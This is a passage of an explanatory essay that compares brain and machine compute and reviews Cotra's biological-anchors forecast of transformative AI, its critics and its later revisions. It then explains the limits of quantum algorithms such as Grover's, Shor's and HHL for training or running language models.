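| 10^13 | 0.01 | 10 watts | 10^22 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 kilowatt | 10^24 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 100 kilowatts | 10^26 |
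| 10^21 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | 10^30 |

The largest known training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times as much compute as a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in thirty years. If the brain instead computes at 10^17 FLOP/s, the training run used five times as much, and if the brain computes at 10^21 FLOP/s, the training run used a two-thousandth as much.

The brain's advantage in energy efficiency is just as uncertain. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 50 times as much computation per watt as the chip. At 10^17 FLOP/s it does 5,000 times as much, and at 10^13 only half as much.

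Comparing the energy that brains and machines use on a task doesn't require knowing the brain's FLOP/s. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi, a rack of 72 GB200s generated about 72,000 tokens per second. At the chips' rated power of 1,200 watts each, that is 1.2 joules per token, including the energy used to read the prompts. A typical person reads three or four words per second, and the brain uses 5 to 7 joules in the time it takes to read one. So a large model can already write a word with less energy than a person's brain uses while reading it. The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because it leaves out cooling and other equipment, and because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before a short answer. However, the brain's figure also includes energy spent on much besides reading.

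Training takes far more energy. At 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 350 gigawatt-hours, as much as 67,000 brains use in thirty years. But developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow, while each person has to learn from the beginning.

### From brain compute to a date

By 2020, a $10,000 V100 could perform the 10^14 operations per second that Moravec had estimated for the brain, but nobody could make it think like a person. Enough compute to run such a mind is of little use without enough to train it. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, therefore based a forecast on the compute needed for training.

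Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", asks when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. Epoch AI summarised the argument in 2022. Its premises are:

1. Training one very large model is a possible way to get transformative AI.
2. Compute is the main thing that developers lack for this.
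3. The compute that went into "training" the human brain is a guide to how much a machine would need.
4. Trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending show when developers could afford that amount.

The brain's training can be counted in several ways, so Cotra used six and gave each a weight. The amounts in the table assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
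|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | The same network with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | The same network with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
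| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six amounts are much too low.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human inventions are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the unadjusted figure implied that some AI systems of the time should already have been transformative.

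The network anchors assume a model that does as much arithmetic per second of experience as the brain, with the typical number of parameters for a network of that speed. Scaling laws then give the number of training examples. Each example lasts one "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Judging a guess at the next word takes about a second, while judging a business plan may take months. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the median estimate about 300-fold, and Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

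The evolution anchor assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a small worm. Some people have treated it as an upper limit on the compute needed to produce human intelligence, since evolution did produce it. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the anchor counts only the animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating their environment, which could take far more compute.

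To estimate when developers could afford these amounts, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

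### Whether biology says anything about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that measuring the brain's compute reveals how much evolution's design uses, but almost nothing about how much a different design needs. People built aeroplanes in the early twentieth century because they had worked out how, and nobody could have predicted the date by measuring birds. Cotra's long-horizon anchor was only loosely connected to the brain, since it required ten trillion times as much compute as the raw figure for one human lifetime. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he predicted that even two years before such AI arrived, somebody would publish a biological estimate putting it 30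 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. He said the report estimated when it would become affordable to build transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, without predicting that it would be built that way. A better method could only bring the date forward. On the blog Cold Takes, he described the method as a way to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. He argued that even some of the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable within the century, so people should take the possibility of transformative AI in that time seriously.

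That is a good defence of the method, but it weakens the forecast. If 2052 is roughly when the slow route becomes affordable, and faster routes may exist, the best guess for transformative AI should be earlier than 2052. Yudkowsky made this point too. Cotra did not move the date much, reasoning that obstacles such as regulation could also cause delays.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a more practical criticism, that the elaborate model depended mostly on one or two uncertain numbers. The most important was probably the falling price of chips. Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra admitted to doing "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had based that part of the forecast mainly on one study of image recognition.

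### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the biggest mistake. The image-recognition study had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, which won ImageNet in 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a real transformative task would be slower, and assumed about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated threefold a year for frontier AI. Scott Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that matching AlexNet was an easy target for which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while frontier AI still had plenty of room for them.

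By Alexander's account, Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, which is 10^11 times as much. Reaching it would take 20 years at 3.6-fold a year, until 2040, or 11 years at 10.7-fold, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 partly because growth slows over time in the model.

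Revised forecasts gave earlier dates. Cotra's personal median had dropped to 2040 by 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

The largest known training run, in 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become three to six times as efficient every year since 2020, the same result would have taken between 10^29 and 4 × 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2020, well beyond the lifetime anchor of 10^28. AI hasn't yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so that anchor was probably too low, unless the effects are slow to appear. At recent growth rates, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor between 2026 and 2028 and the medium-horizon one between 2028 and 2030, though limited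 chip supply could delay both.

The brain estimate has little influence on these dates. Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, but effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year increases by that much in only four years. This partly vindicates the method, since a poor estimate of the brain changes the date by only a few years. But a date of around 2030 would also be weak evidence that the brain was a good guide, because a requirement a hundred times larger or smaller would have moved the date by only two years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it adds up over the whole period.

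Alexander thinks Cotra was right to predict, when many people doubted it, that AI would keep improving smoothly as compute grew. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better, and the first seems to be happening. Alexander agrees with the researcher Marius Hobbhahn that Cotra's model was overconfident. It treated the pace of algorithmic progress as a fixed number instead of a range, so it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

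When Alexander wrote this in February 2026, AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. By November, the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help, so Davidson's addition to the model now matters more. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, a decade later than Crox's result but twelve years earlier than Cotra's original median.

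### Learning from little data

Machines need far more data than people do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard 73 million by age ten. A person who read 3.5 words per second for eight hours a day would read 1.1 billion words in thirty years. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as many.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in its first ten years, almost exactly as much as GPT-3's training took. But GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, about 4,000 times the number of words a child hears in that time. On this estimate, people learn with no less compute than GPT-3 and use much more of it per word.

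One reply is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each retina sends about 20 million bits per second to the brain. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives almost 800 terabytes through both eyes in ten years. That is about eight times as much data as Beam's training text, which comes to 95 terabytes at about four bytes per token.

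Counting raw bytes exaggerates the difference, though. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same from one moment to the next, while text is a compact record of things people thought worth writing down. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain how children learn language from so few words. People also learn from less data in games, where the senses add almost nothing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in training, while a professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

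Another reply is that much of the learning happened during evolution, so a newborn's brain isn't a random network. The evolution anchor takes this idea to its extreme. But the results of that learning have to fit into the genome, which holds less than one gigabyte. That is far too little to specify 10^14 synapses, or even the weights of a modern language model. It is enough to describe a good learning method and a useful starting layout, which is probably most of what people inherit.

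If so, there may be a way for machines to learn as efficiently as children, and discovering it would greatly change the forecasts. Cotra's network anchors are at least 10,000 times higher than the lifetime anchor, mainly because they assume machines will keep needing as much data as scaling laws suggest. A machine that learned like a child might need closer to 10^24 FLOP, which a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could perform in under half an hour at 40% utilisation.

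## What a quantum computer could and could not speed up

A better learning method would reduce the number of operations that AI needs. Quantum computers can also do some tasks in far fewer operations than any known method for ordinary, or classical, computers. But each quantum operation takes much longer than one on a classical chip, and this is unlikely to change, according to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop. Any speed advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations.

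### Amplitudes that cancel

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, a physical system such as a single ion or a tiny superconducting circuit. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, describe its state. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude, and destroys the previous state. A qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0 in 36% of measurements and 1 in 64%.

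Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One basic operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a 0 into amplitudes of 0.71 and 0.71, and a 1 into amplitudes of 0.71 and −0.71. Applied once to a qubit at 0, it produces a fair coin toss. If it acts a second time, the amplitude for 1 receives two contributions:

0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × (−0.71) = 0.

The amplitudes contributing to 0 add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to be 0 again, whereas a second coin toss never undoes the first. This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference.

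A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A single operation can change all of them, so a quantum computer can check every string in one pass. This is the source of the popular idea that it tries every answer at once. But measuring the qubits then returns only one string, at random. If one string in a million is right, the chance of getting it is one in a million, the same as guessing. *Quantum-Accelerated Wireless Communications* (2025) calls it a misunderstanding that this parallelism gives an advantage by itself. A useful algorithm also has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do that only for certain problems.

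### Three kinds of speedup

Quantum speedup is how much a quantum algorithm's advantage over the best classical one grows as problems get larger. It can be exponential, quadratic or conditional, depending on the problem.

Exponential speedups exploit a special structure in the problem. In 1994, Peter Shor published a fast quantum method for factoring, which would break RSA, an encryption system that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. The method finds a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, leaving remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 2^2 = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

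The pattern for a 600-digit number is far too long to find by listing powers. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for all the exponents together and then combine the amplitudes so that they mostly cancel except at values that reveal the pattern's length. Doubling the length of the number makes this about eight times as much work. The work for the best known classical method grows faster than any fixed power of the length. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, but *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats the long failure to find one as strong evidence that none exists.

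Simulating molecules is the other main example. An exact description of electrons that can occupy 50 positions takes up to 2^50, or about 10^15, amplitudes. Each further position doubles that number but requires only one more qubit on a quantum computer. A quantum computer can efficiently simulate how such a system changes over time, but finding the system's lowest-energy state, which chemists often want, is probably hard in the worst case even for quantum computers.

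Quadratic speedups apply to almost any search. Suppose that one of four face-down cards is an ace. Two qubits can represent the four positions, each with an amplitude of 0.5. In Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, the check reverses the sign of the ace's amplitude, which gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The next operation reflects each amplitude about their average, 0.25, so the three at 0.5 fall to 0 and the one at −0.5 rises to 1. A measurement then finds the ace with certainty after a single check, whereas turning over cards could take three.

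Grover's algorithm needs about 0.79 × √N checks to find the right one among N candidates, while trying them one by one takes N/2 on average. For a trillion candidates, that is about 790,000 checks instead of 500 billion. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better without using some structure in the problem.

In 2009, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd found a quantum method that can solve some huge systems of linear equations exponentially faster. The speedup holds only if the equations have a suitable structure, the computer doesn't have to load them from a large file, and the user wants a summary of the solution instead of every number in it.

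### Why one reliable qubit takes many

A typical physical qubit makes an error about once in every thousand operations, and factoring a large number takes around a billion operations. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit destroys its amplitudes, so engineers can't protect a qubit the way they can a classical bit, by storing copies and taking a majority vote. Instead, they spread one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly measure whether small groups of them agree. The results show where errors occurred without revealing the stored state, and a classical program called a decoder uses them to work out the most likely errors.

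Adding qubits also adds places where errors can happen, so it helps only if the parts fail less often than a certain threshold. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the relation as

logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Here p is the failure rate of the parts, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code's distance, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without detection. Increasing d by 2 divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

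In 2024, errors on Google's Willow chip fell in this way as the code grew. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported that each increase in code size cut errors by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 physical qubits for one logical qubit, which failed in 0.143% of correction rounds, each lasting 1.1 microseconds.

Lavasani and colleagues, at the company Quantinuum, did much better in October 2026 with Helios, which uses ions as qubits. Each step cut errors about 12-fold. With 73 physical qubits, their logical qubit failed about five times per million rounds.

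This difference greatly affects how large a useful machine has to be. If both trends continued, reaching one failure per trillion rounds would take about 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit at Willow's rate of improvement and about 660 at Helios's. Neither extrapolation is safe, because the best Helios figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs, and Google found that rare bursts of errors, about one an hour, limited how far a simpler code could improve.

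Helios is also slow. Its fastest decoders take a few hundred microseconds per round, about a tenth of the round's total time. This implies that each round lasts several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, identifies speed as the main constraint now.

Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing them. Error-correcting codes make some operations easy, but every useful algorithm also needs a harder kind, such as the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. To perform one, the computer uses up qubits specially prepared in "magic states", and making these reliably takes much of its time and hardware. Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025), in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, tested a way to prepare them with fewer resources at Google. Discarding attempts that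 showed signs of error cut the error rate 40-fold, to about one in 10,000, but left only 8% of attempts.

### The machines of late 2026

Today's machines have too few physical qubits for long calculations with error correction. Helios has 98 physical qubits, according to TechSpot's *This 98-qubit quantum computer moves ions around to compute more efficiently*, so it can hold only one logical qubit made of 73 physical qubits. IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120 physical qubits and can run over 7,500 operations, as Dotson (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*. Nighthawk r3 will have 520 physical qubits, and IBM plans to link two of these processors in 2027.

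Error protection can make a small calculation less likely to succeed. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) describes a tiny Grover search that succeeded 76% of the time on bare physical qubits and less often on error-protected logical qubits.

Quantum computers may already beat classical ones at artificial tasks, but their lead can be brief. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 76 physical qubits on an IBM chip to draw random samples from a distribution that they estimate today's classical methods can't reproduce. Their method detects errors but can't correct them, so they discarded more than 99.9% of runs. Other researchers had simulated an earlier version of the experiment using about 159 hours of H100 time, and the team then rearranged the circuit to block that simulation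 method.

Companies plan a large jump in capability around 2029. IBM aims to build Starling, a machine with about 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Quantinuum expects a fault-tolerant machine, one that can keep correcting errors throughout a long calculation, by 2029 or earlier. The estimates below of what such machines could do come from *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) and assume that one in a thousand operations on the physical qubits fails.

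| Task | Logical qubits | Hard gates | Physical qubits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a small magnetic system | 100 | 10^5 | 87,000 | 2 seconds |
| Energy of a molecule | 1,000 | 10^9 | 2.2 million | 8 hours |
| Energy of a material | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^14 | 2.8 billion | 14 years |
| Choosing an investment portfolio | 10^6 | 10^29 | 17 billion | 2.4 × 10^17 years |

Starling would be large enough for the magnetic system, but the molecule would require about five times as many logical qubits and ten times as many operations as Starling could provide. Newer methods could greatly reduce the portfolio estimate, but it is currently far beyond Starling's capacity.

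Such estimates are calculations about machines that nobody has built, and they have fallen quickly. In 2019, the best design for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number needed 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut this to under a million qubits and less than a week. By November 2026, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) had reached 2.66 days on a million qubits, or 13.5 hours on 51,703 qubits with a newer code and a kind of qubit suited to it. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to reduce the number of Toffoli gates, which was about 2.7 billion in the 2019 design.

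DARPA, the US military's research agency, is examining whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. In October 2026 it admitted Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ and Diraq to the programme's final stage, according to *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026). IBM (2026) says independent experts test a company's hardware and designs at this stage. Admission therefore suggests that a company's plan is credible, but the machine may still fail.

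### When a quadratic speedup pays

Grover's algorithm matters most for general computing because it applies so widely. Whether it saves time depends on how slow each quantum step is. Suppose a chip checks c candidates per second, and a quantum computer performs q logical steps per second, each checking a superposition of candidates. To search N candidates, the chip takes N/c seconds and the quantum computer √N/q. The two are equal when √N = c/q, which happens at a running time of

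T = c/q^2.

If a chip makes 10^15 checks a second, roughly the H100's rate for 16-bit operations, and a quantum computer performs 10^4 logical steps a second, both take the same time on a search that lasts 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The chip finishes any shorter search first. The table shows how this comparison changes with more chips or a faster quantum computer.

| Logical steps per second | Break-even with one chip | Break-even with 1,000 chips |
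|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 116 days | 317 years |
| 10^6 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Making the quantum computer 100 times faster shortens the break-even time by a factor of 10,000, because that time is proportional to the square of q. But the 116-day search takes 10^11 consecutive steps, a thousand times as many as IBM's target for Starling.

This calculation simplifies a lot. Using the exact numbers of checks, 0.79 × √N and N/2, lengthens the break-even time by 23%. Treating a check as one operation on both machines causes a much larger error. If a check takes 1,000 operations on each, c and q both fall 1,000-fold and the break-even time rises from 116 days to 317 years. The calculation also assumes that the classical computer tries every candidate, although cleverer methods exist for many problems. One simplification favors the classical side, because the calculation compares many chips with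 a single quantum computer. If 1,000 quantum computers each searched a share of the candidates, the break-even time against 1,000 chips would return to 116 days, but each quantum computer would probably cost far more than a chip. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running either machine.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google made a similar calculation from detailed designs in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They estimated that one Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds, or about 6,000 a second, so 10^4 steps a second is slightly high. If each check takes 100 Toffoli gates, they estimated that the quantum computer would break even after 2.4 hours against one core of an ordinary processor, which they assumed could make 30 million checks a second, and after 100 days against 1,000 cores. For a realistic case, a quantum version of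 simulated annealing, which looks for good solutions by making random changes, they estimated 320 days against one core and 880 years against 1,000.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) asked how complicated each check could be if a quantum computer had to overtake a classical chip within about two weeks. They compared a single specialised chip with a hypothetical future quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits, all working at once. With a quadratic speedup, each check could contain at most 68 yes-or-no operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication, and hardly any useful check is that simple. Later work supports this result. For example, *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical chips are still faster and cheaper for Bitcoin mining.

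Slow data input also limits quantum computers, even when the algorithm offers an exponential speedup. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical future quantum computer could take in 1 gigabit per second, while an existing chip takes in 10,000 gigabits. Loading a terabyte would take 2.2 hours instead of 0.8 seconds. Searching a database with Grover's algorithm makes little sense because loading N entries takes longer than the √N steps of the search. The best uses are long calculations on little data, such as factoring one number or simulating one molecule.

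### Faster gates, better codes and larger speedups

Optimists reply that these estimates depend on today's designs. Babbush and colleagues calculated that, against 1,000 classical cores, gates ten times as fast would cut the break-even time for annealing from 880 years to 8.8, and gates 100 times as fast would cut it to 32 days. Preparing many magic states in parallel could provide a speedup in that range, but would require many more qubits. A thousandfold speedup would cut the time to 7.7 hours, but they think achieving it would probably take a breakthrough. Classical chips are improving too, and if performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, quantum computers must get about 26% faster each year to keep the break-even time from rising.

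Better codes mainly reduce the number of qubits needed, which makes it more practical to prepare magic states in parallel. They can't make up for slow hardware. Babbush and colleagues estimated about 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate for a large machine that, like Helios, uses ions. At that speed, the break-even time against one chip would rise from 116 days to over 9,000 years. Better circuits also help. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), on pricing financial risk, used them to reach a less pessimistic estimate than Babbush and colleagues did, but still found a quadratic speedup unlikely to give an advantage on early machines.

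Larger polynomial speedups would make the biggest difference. With a cubic speedup, a task that takes M steps on a quantum computer takes M^3 on a classical one, and with a quartic speedup it takes M^4. Babbush and colleagues applied these to the annealing example, although nobody knows of an algorithm that achieves them there:

| Speedup | Break-even with 1 core | With 1,000 cores | With 1 million cores |
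|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

With a quartic speedup, a quantum computer would overtake even a million classical cores within an afternoon. But few such algorithms exist. One, by Matthew Hastings, finds a weak pattern hidden in noisy multidimensional data. Hoefler and colleagues add that a quartic speedup is the most a quantum computer can achieve on problems without structure, so any larger speedup has to exploit structure, as Shor's algorithm does. Babbush and colleagues thought some uses of quantum linear algebra might give speedups somewhat better than quadratic.

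## Whether quantum computers could train or run AI models

The hope that quantum computers will speed up AI rests on two premises:

1. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is linear algebra, mostly matrix multiplication.
2. Quantum computers can do some linear algebra exponentially faster than classical ones.

Both premises are true, but they don't justify optimists' conclusion that quantum computers could do for AI what GPUs did after 2012, because the linear algebra in the second premise is not the kind that language models mostly use.

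### Solving equations with amplitudes

The second premise comes from an algorithm known as HHL, after its inventors' initials. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, which a journal published the next year, considered equations of the form Ax = b. A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers, and x is the list to find. A case with two unknowns is

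0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1
0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0.

Most lists change direction when A multiplies them, but a few, called eigenvectors, only stretch or shrink. Here, A leaves (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1). These factors, 1 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues. To solve the equations, split b into eigenvectors and divide each part by its eigenvalue:

b = (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)
x = (0.5, 0.5)/1 + (0.5, −0.5)/0.5 = (1.5, −0.5).

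HHL does this with b stored in the amplitudes of a few qubits. Forty qubits have enough amplitudes for a trillion numbers. An operation based on A then rotates the part of b along each eigenvector at a speed set by its eigenvalue, and interference records the eigenvalues in extra qubits. The computer uses the eigenvalues to rescale each part, a step that sometimes fails and has to be repeated. The final amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. In the example, a measurement would return the first position 90% of the time and the second 10%.

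Let N be the number of unknowns, s the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, and ε the acceptable error. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 2 in the example. Leaving out constant factors, the two running times are

- quantum: log(N) × s × κ / ε
- classical: N × s × √κ × log(1/ε).

Even this exponential speedup may not save time. With a trillion unknowns, ten non-zero entries per row, κ = 10 and 1% error, the quantum computer needs about 400,000 steps, or 40 seconds at 10,000 logical steps a second. The matrix entries would fill the memory of 250 H100s, which could run the classical method in about a third of a second if exchanging results took no time.

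### The fine print for a trillion parameters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out HHL's requirements in *Read the fine print* (*Nature Physics*, 2015). Nearly all of them would be hard to meet for a language model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6.

A quantum computer would have to load data quickly. Kimi's weights take up 500 GB. At the 1 gigabit per second that Hoefler and colleagues assumed for a future quantum computer, loading them would take 1.1 hours. A rack of GB200 chips reads them in 0.87 milliseconds. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so the quantum computer might have to reload the weights for every token.

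Many proposals therefore assume quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many positions in superposition. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues explain in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) that the leading design uses only a few active parts for each lookup, but error correction would have to cover every part, which would cancel the advantage. Without error correction, QRAM might be limited to about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) entries. Aaronson writes in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* that a memory with a processor for every stored number wouldn't help, because those processors could solve the equations quickly without a quantum computer.

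HHL also needs a matrix that is mostly zeros or has some other convenient structure. The weight matrices in language models are usually dense. In a dense matrix 8,000 numbers wide, s, the number of nonzero entries per row, is about 8,000, so the running time grows with the matrix's width.

The condition number matters mainly for training, since running a model involves multiplying by matrices rather than solving equations. Newton's method trains a model using the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and each update requires solving a system with one equation per parameter. For a trillion parameters, the curvature matrix has 10^24 entries, far too many for classical computers. But in large networks, many combinations of weights barely affect the loss, so many of the matrix's eigenvalues are close to zero and κ is enormous. Harrow and colleagues suggest solving only the well-conditioned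 part of such a problem. They also showed that HHL's dependence on κ can't improve much unless quantum computers are far more powerful than theorists believe.

Reading out the answer is the worst problem for training. A measurement of x returns one position, so learning all trillion entries takes about a trillion runs. At 40 seconds each, a single update would take over a million years. Running a model is more promising in this respect, because the output is one token. But networks apply a nonlinear function between matrix multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and quantum operations are linear, so the computer would need a computationally demanding workaround at every layer.

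### How classical algorithms caught up

Aaronson also warned that a problem that meets all these conditions may have a fast classical solution. For example, one quantum method for sorting data into clusters needs data that isn't dominated by a few values. On such data, classical random sampling is at most quadratically slower, although the quantum method had seemed exponentially faster than any classical one.

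The best-known example is a 2016 quantum algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products. It starts from a table of users and products and assumes that users fall into a small number of groups with similar tastes. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, while the best classical methods then known took time proportional to the number of users and products. It also came with a way to load the data, so it seemed to avoid the usual objections.

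*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) grew out of failed attempts to prove that no classical algorithm could match a quantum one for making recommendations. The quantum algorithm stores its data in a tree of partial sums of squares. For the list (1, 2, 4, 2), the squares are 1, 4, 16 and 4, so the left half adds up to 5 and the right half to 20. An ordinary computer can go right with probability 20/25 and then choose the 4 with probability 16/20, so it picks the 4 with an overall probability of 64%. Measuring a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the list's entries would return the 4 equally often. With a trillion entries, the classical sampling takes only about 40 steps. Tang combined this kind of sampling with older classical methods to produce equally good recommendations in time that, like the quantum algorithm's, grows with the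 logarithm of the table's size.

Researchers call this dequantization, and they soon developed classical versions of quantum methods for clustering and for finding the main patterns in data. But Tang's algorithm is not practical as it stands. The proven upper bound on its running time grows with the twelfth power of both the number of taste groups and 1/error. For ten groups and 10% error, those two factors alone multiply to 10^24. Tang suspects that the true exponents are much smaller. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) notes that the quantum version could still be faster in practice if the data can be loaded efficiently.

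Aaronson still lists HHL itself among the known superpolynomial speedups. Any quantum computation can be rewritten as a set of equations for HHL, so a fast classical method for all such equations would also let a classical computer run Shor's algorithm quickly. But the equations that come from factoring are nothing like those in AI. Some proposals for training neural networks with HHL have not been ruled out, but they require conditions such as very sparse weights, and Gundlach and colleagues are highly sceptical of them.

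A theorem from November 2026 narrows the search for new quantum speedups. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) shows that on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a classical algorithm can nearly always estimate a quantum algorithm's answer without reading exponentially more of the input. A quantum algorithm can therefore read exponentially less only when the input has special structure. Text and images do have structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out a speedup for AI, but nobody has found structure in them that a quantum computer could use this way. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) stresses that the theorem limits only how much of the input an algorithm reads, not its total computing time.

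### Multiplying matrices on a quantum computer

A quantum computer could also multiply matrices directly. For matrices N numbers wide, the ordinary method takes about N^3 steps and a quantum one about N^2/ε. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys 10^13 times as many operations on a rented H100 as on an error-corrected superconducting quantum computer. At 1% error, the quantum method would therefore become cheaper only when

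10^13 × N^2/0.01 = N^3,

which gives N = 10^15. The matrices in language models are around 10^4 wide. At that size the quantum method needs only 100 times fewer operations, so the price gap would have to shrink by a factor of 10^11. To do that by 2035, quantum computers would have to gain nearly 17-fold a year on classical chips. Gundlach and colleagues find that under almost any assumptions, the break-even date for dense matrix multiplication is after 2050.

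Other steps have the same problem. A quantum version of attention would save at most a factor of 1,000 on a text of a million tokens, and only if each token attended to very few others. Grover's algorithm could search for good training settings, but it would help only with about 10^24 candidates or more. The largest such search that Gundlach and colleagues know of tried several hundred.

### Training a quantum circuit instead

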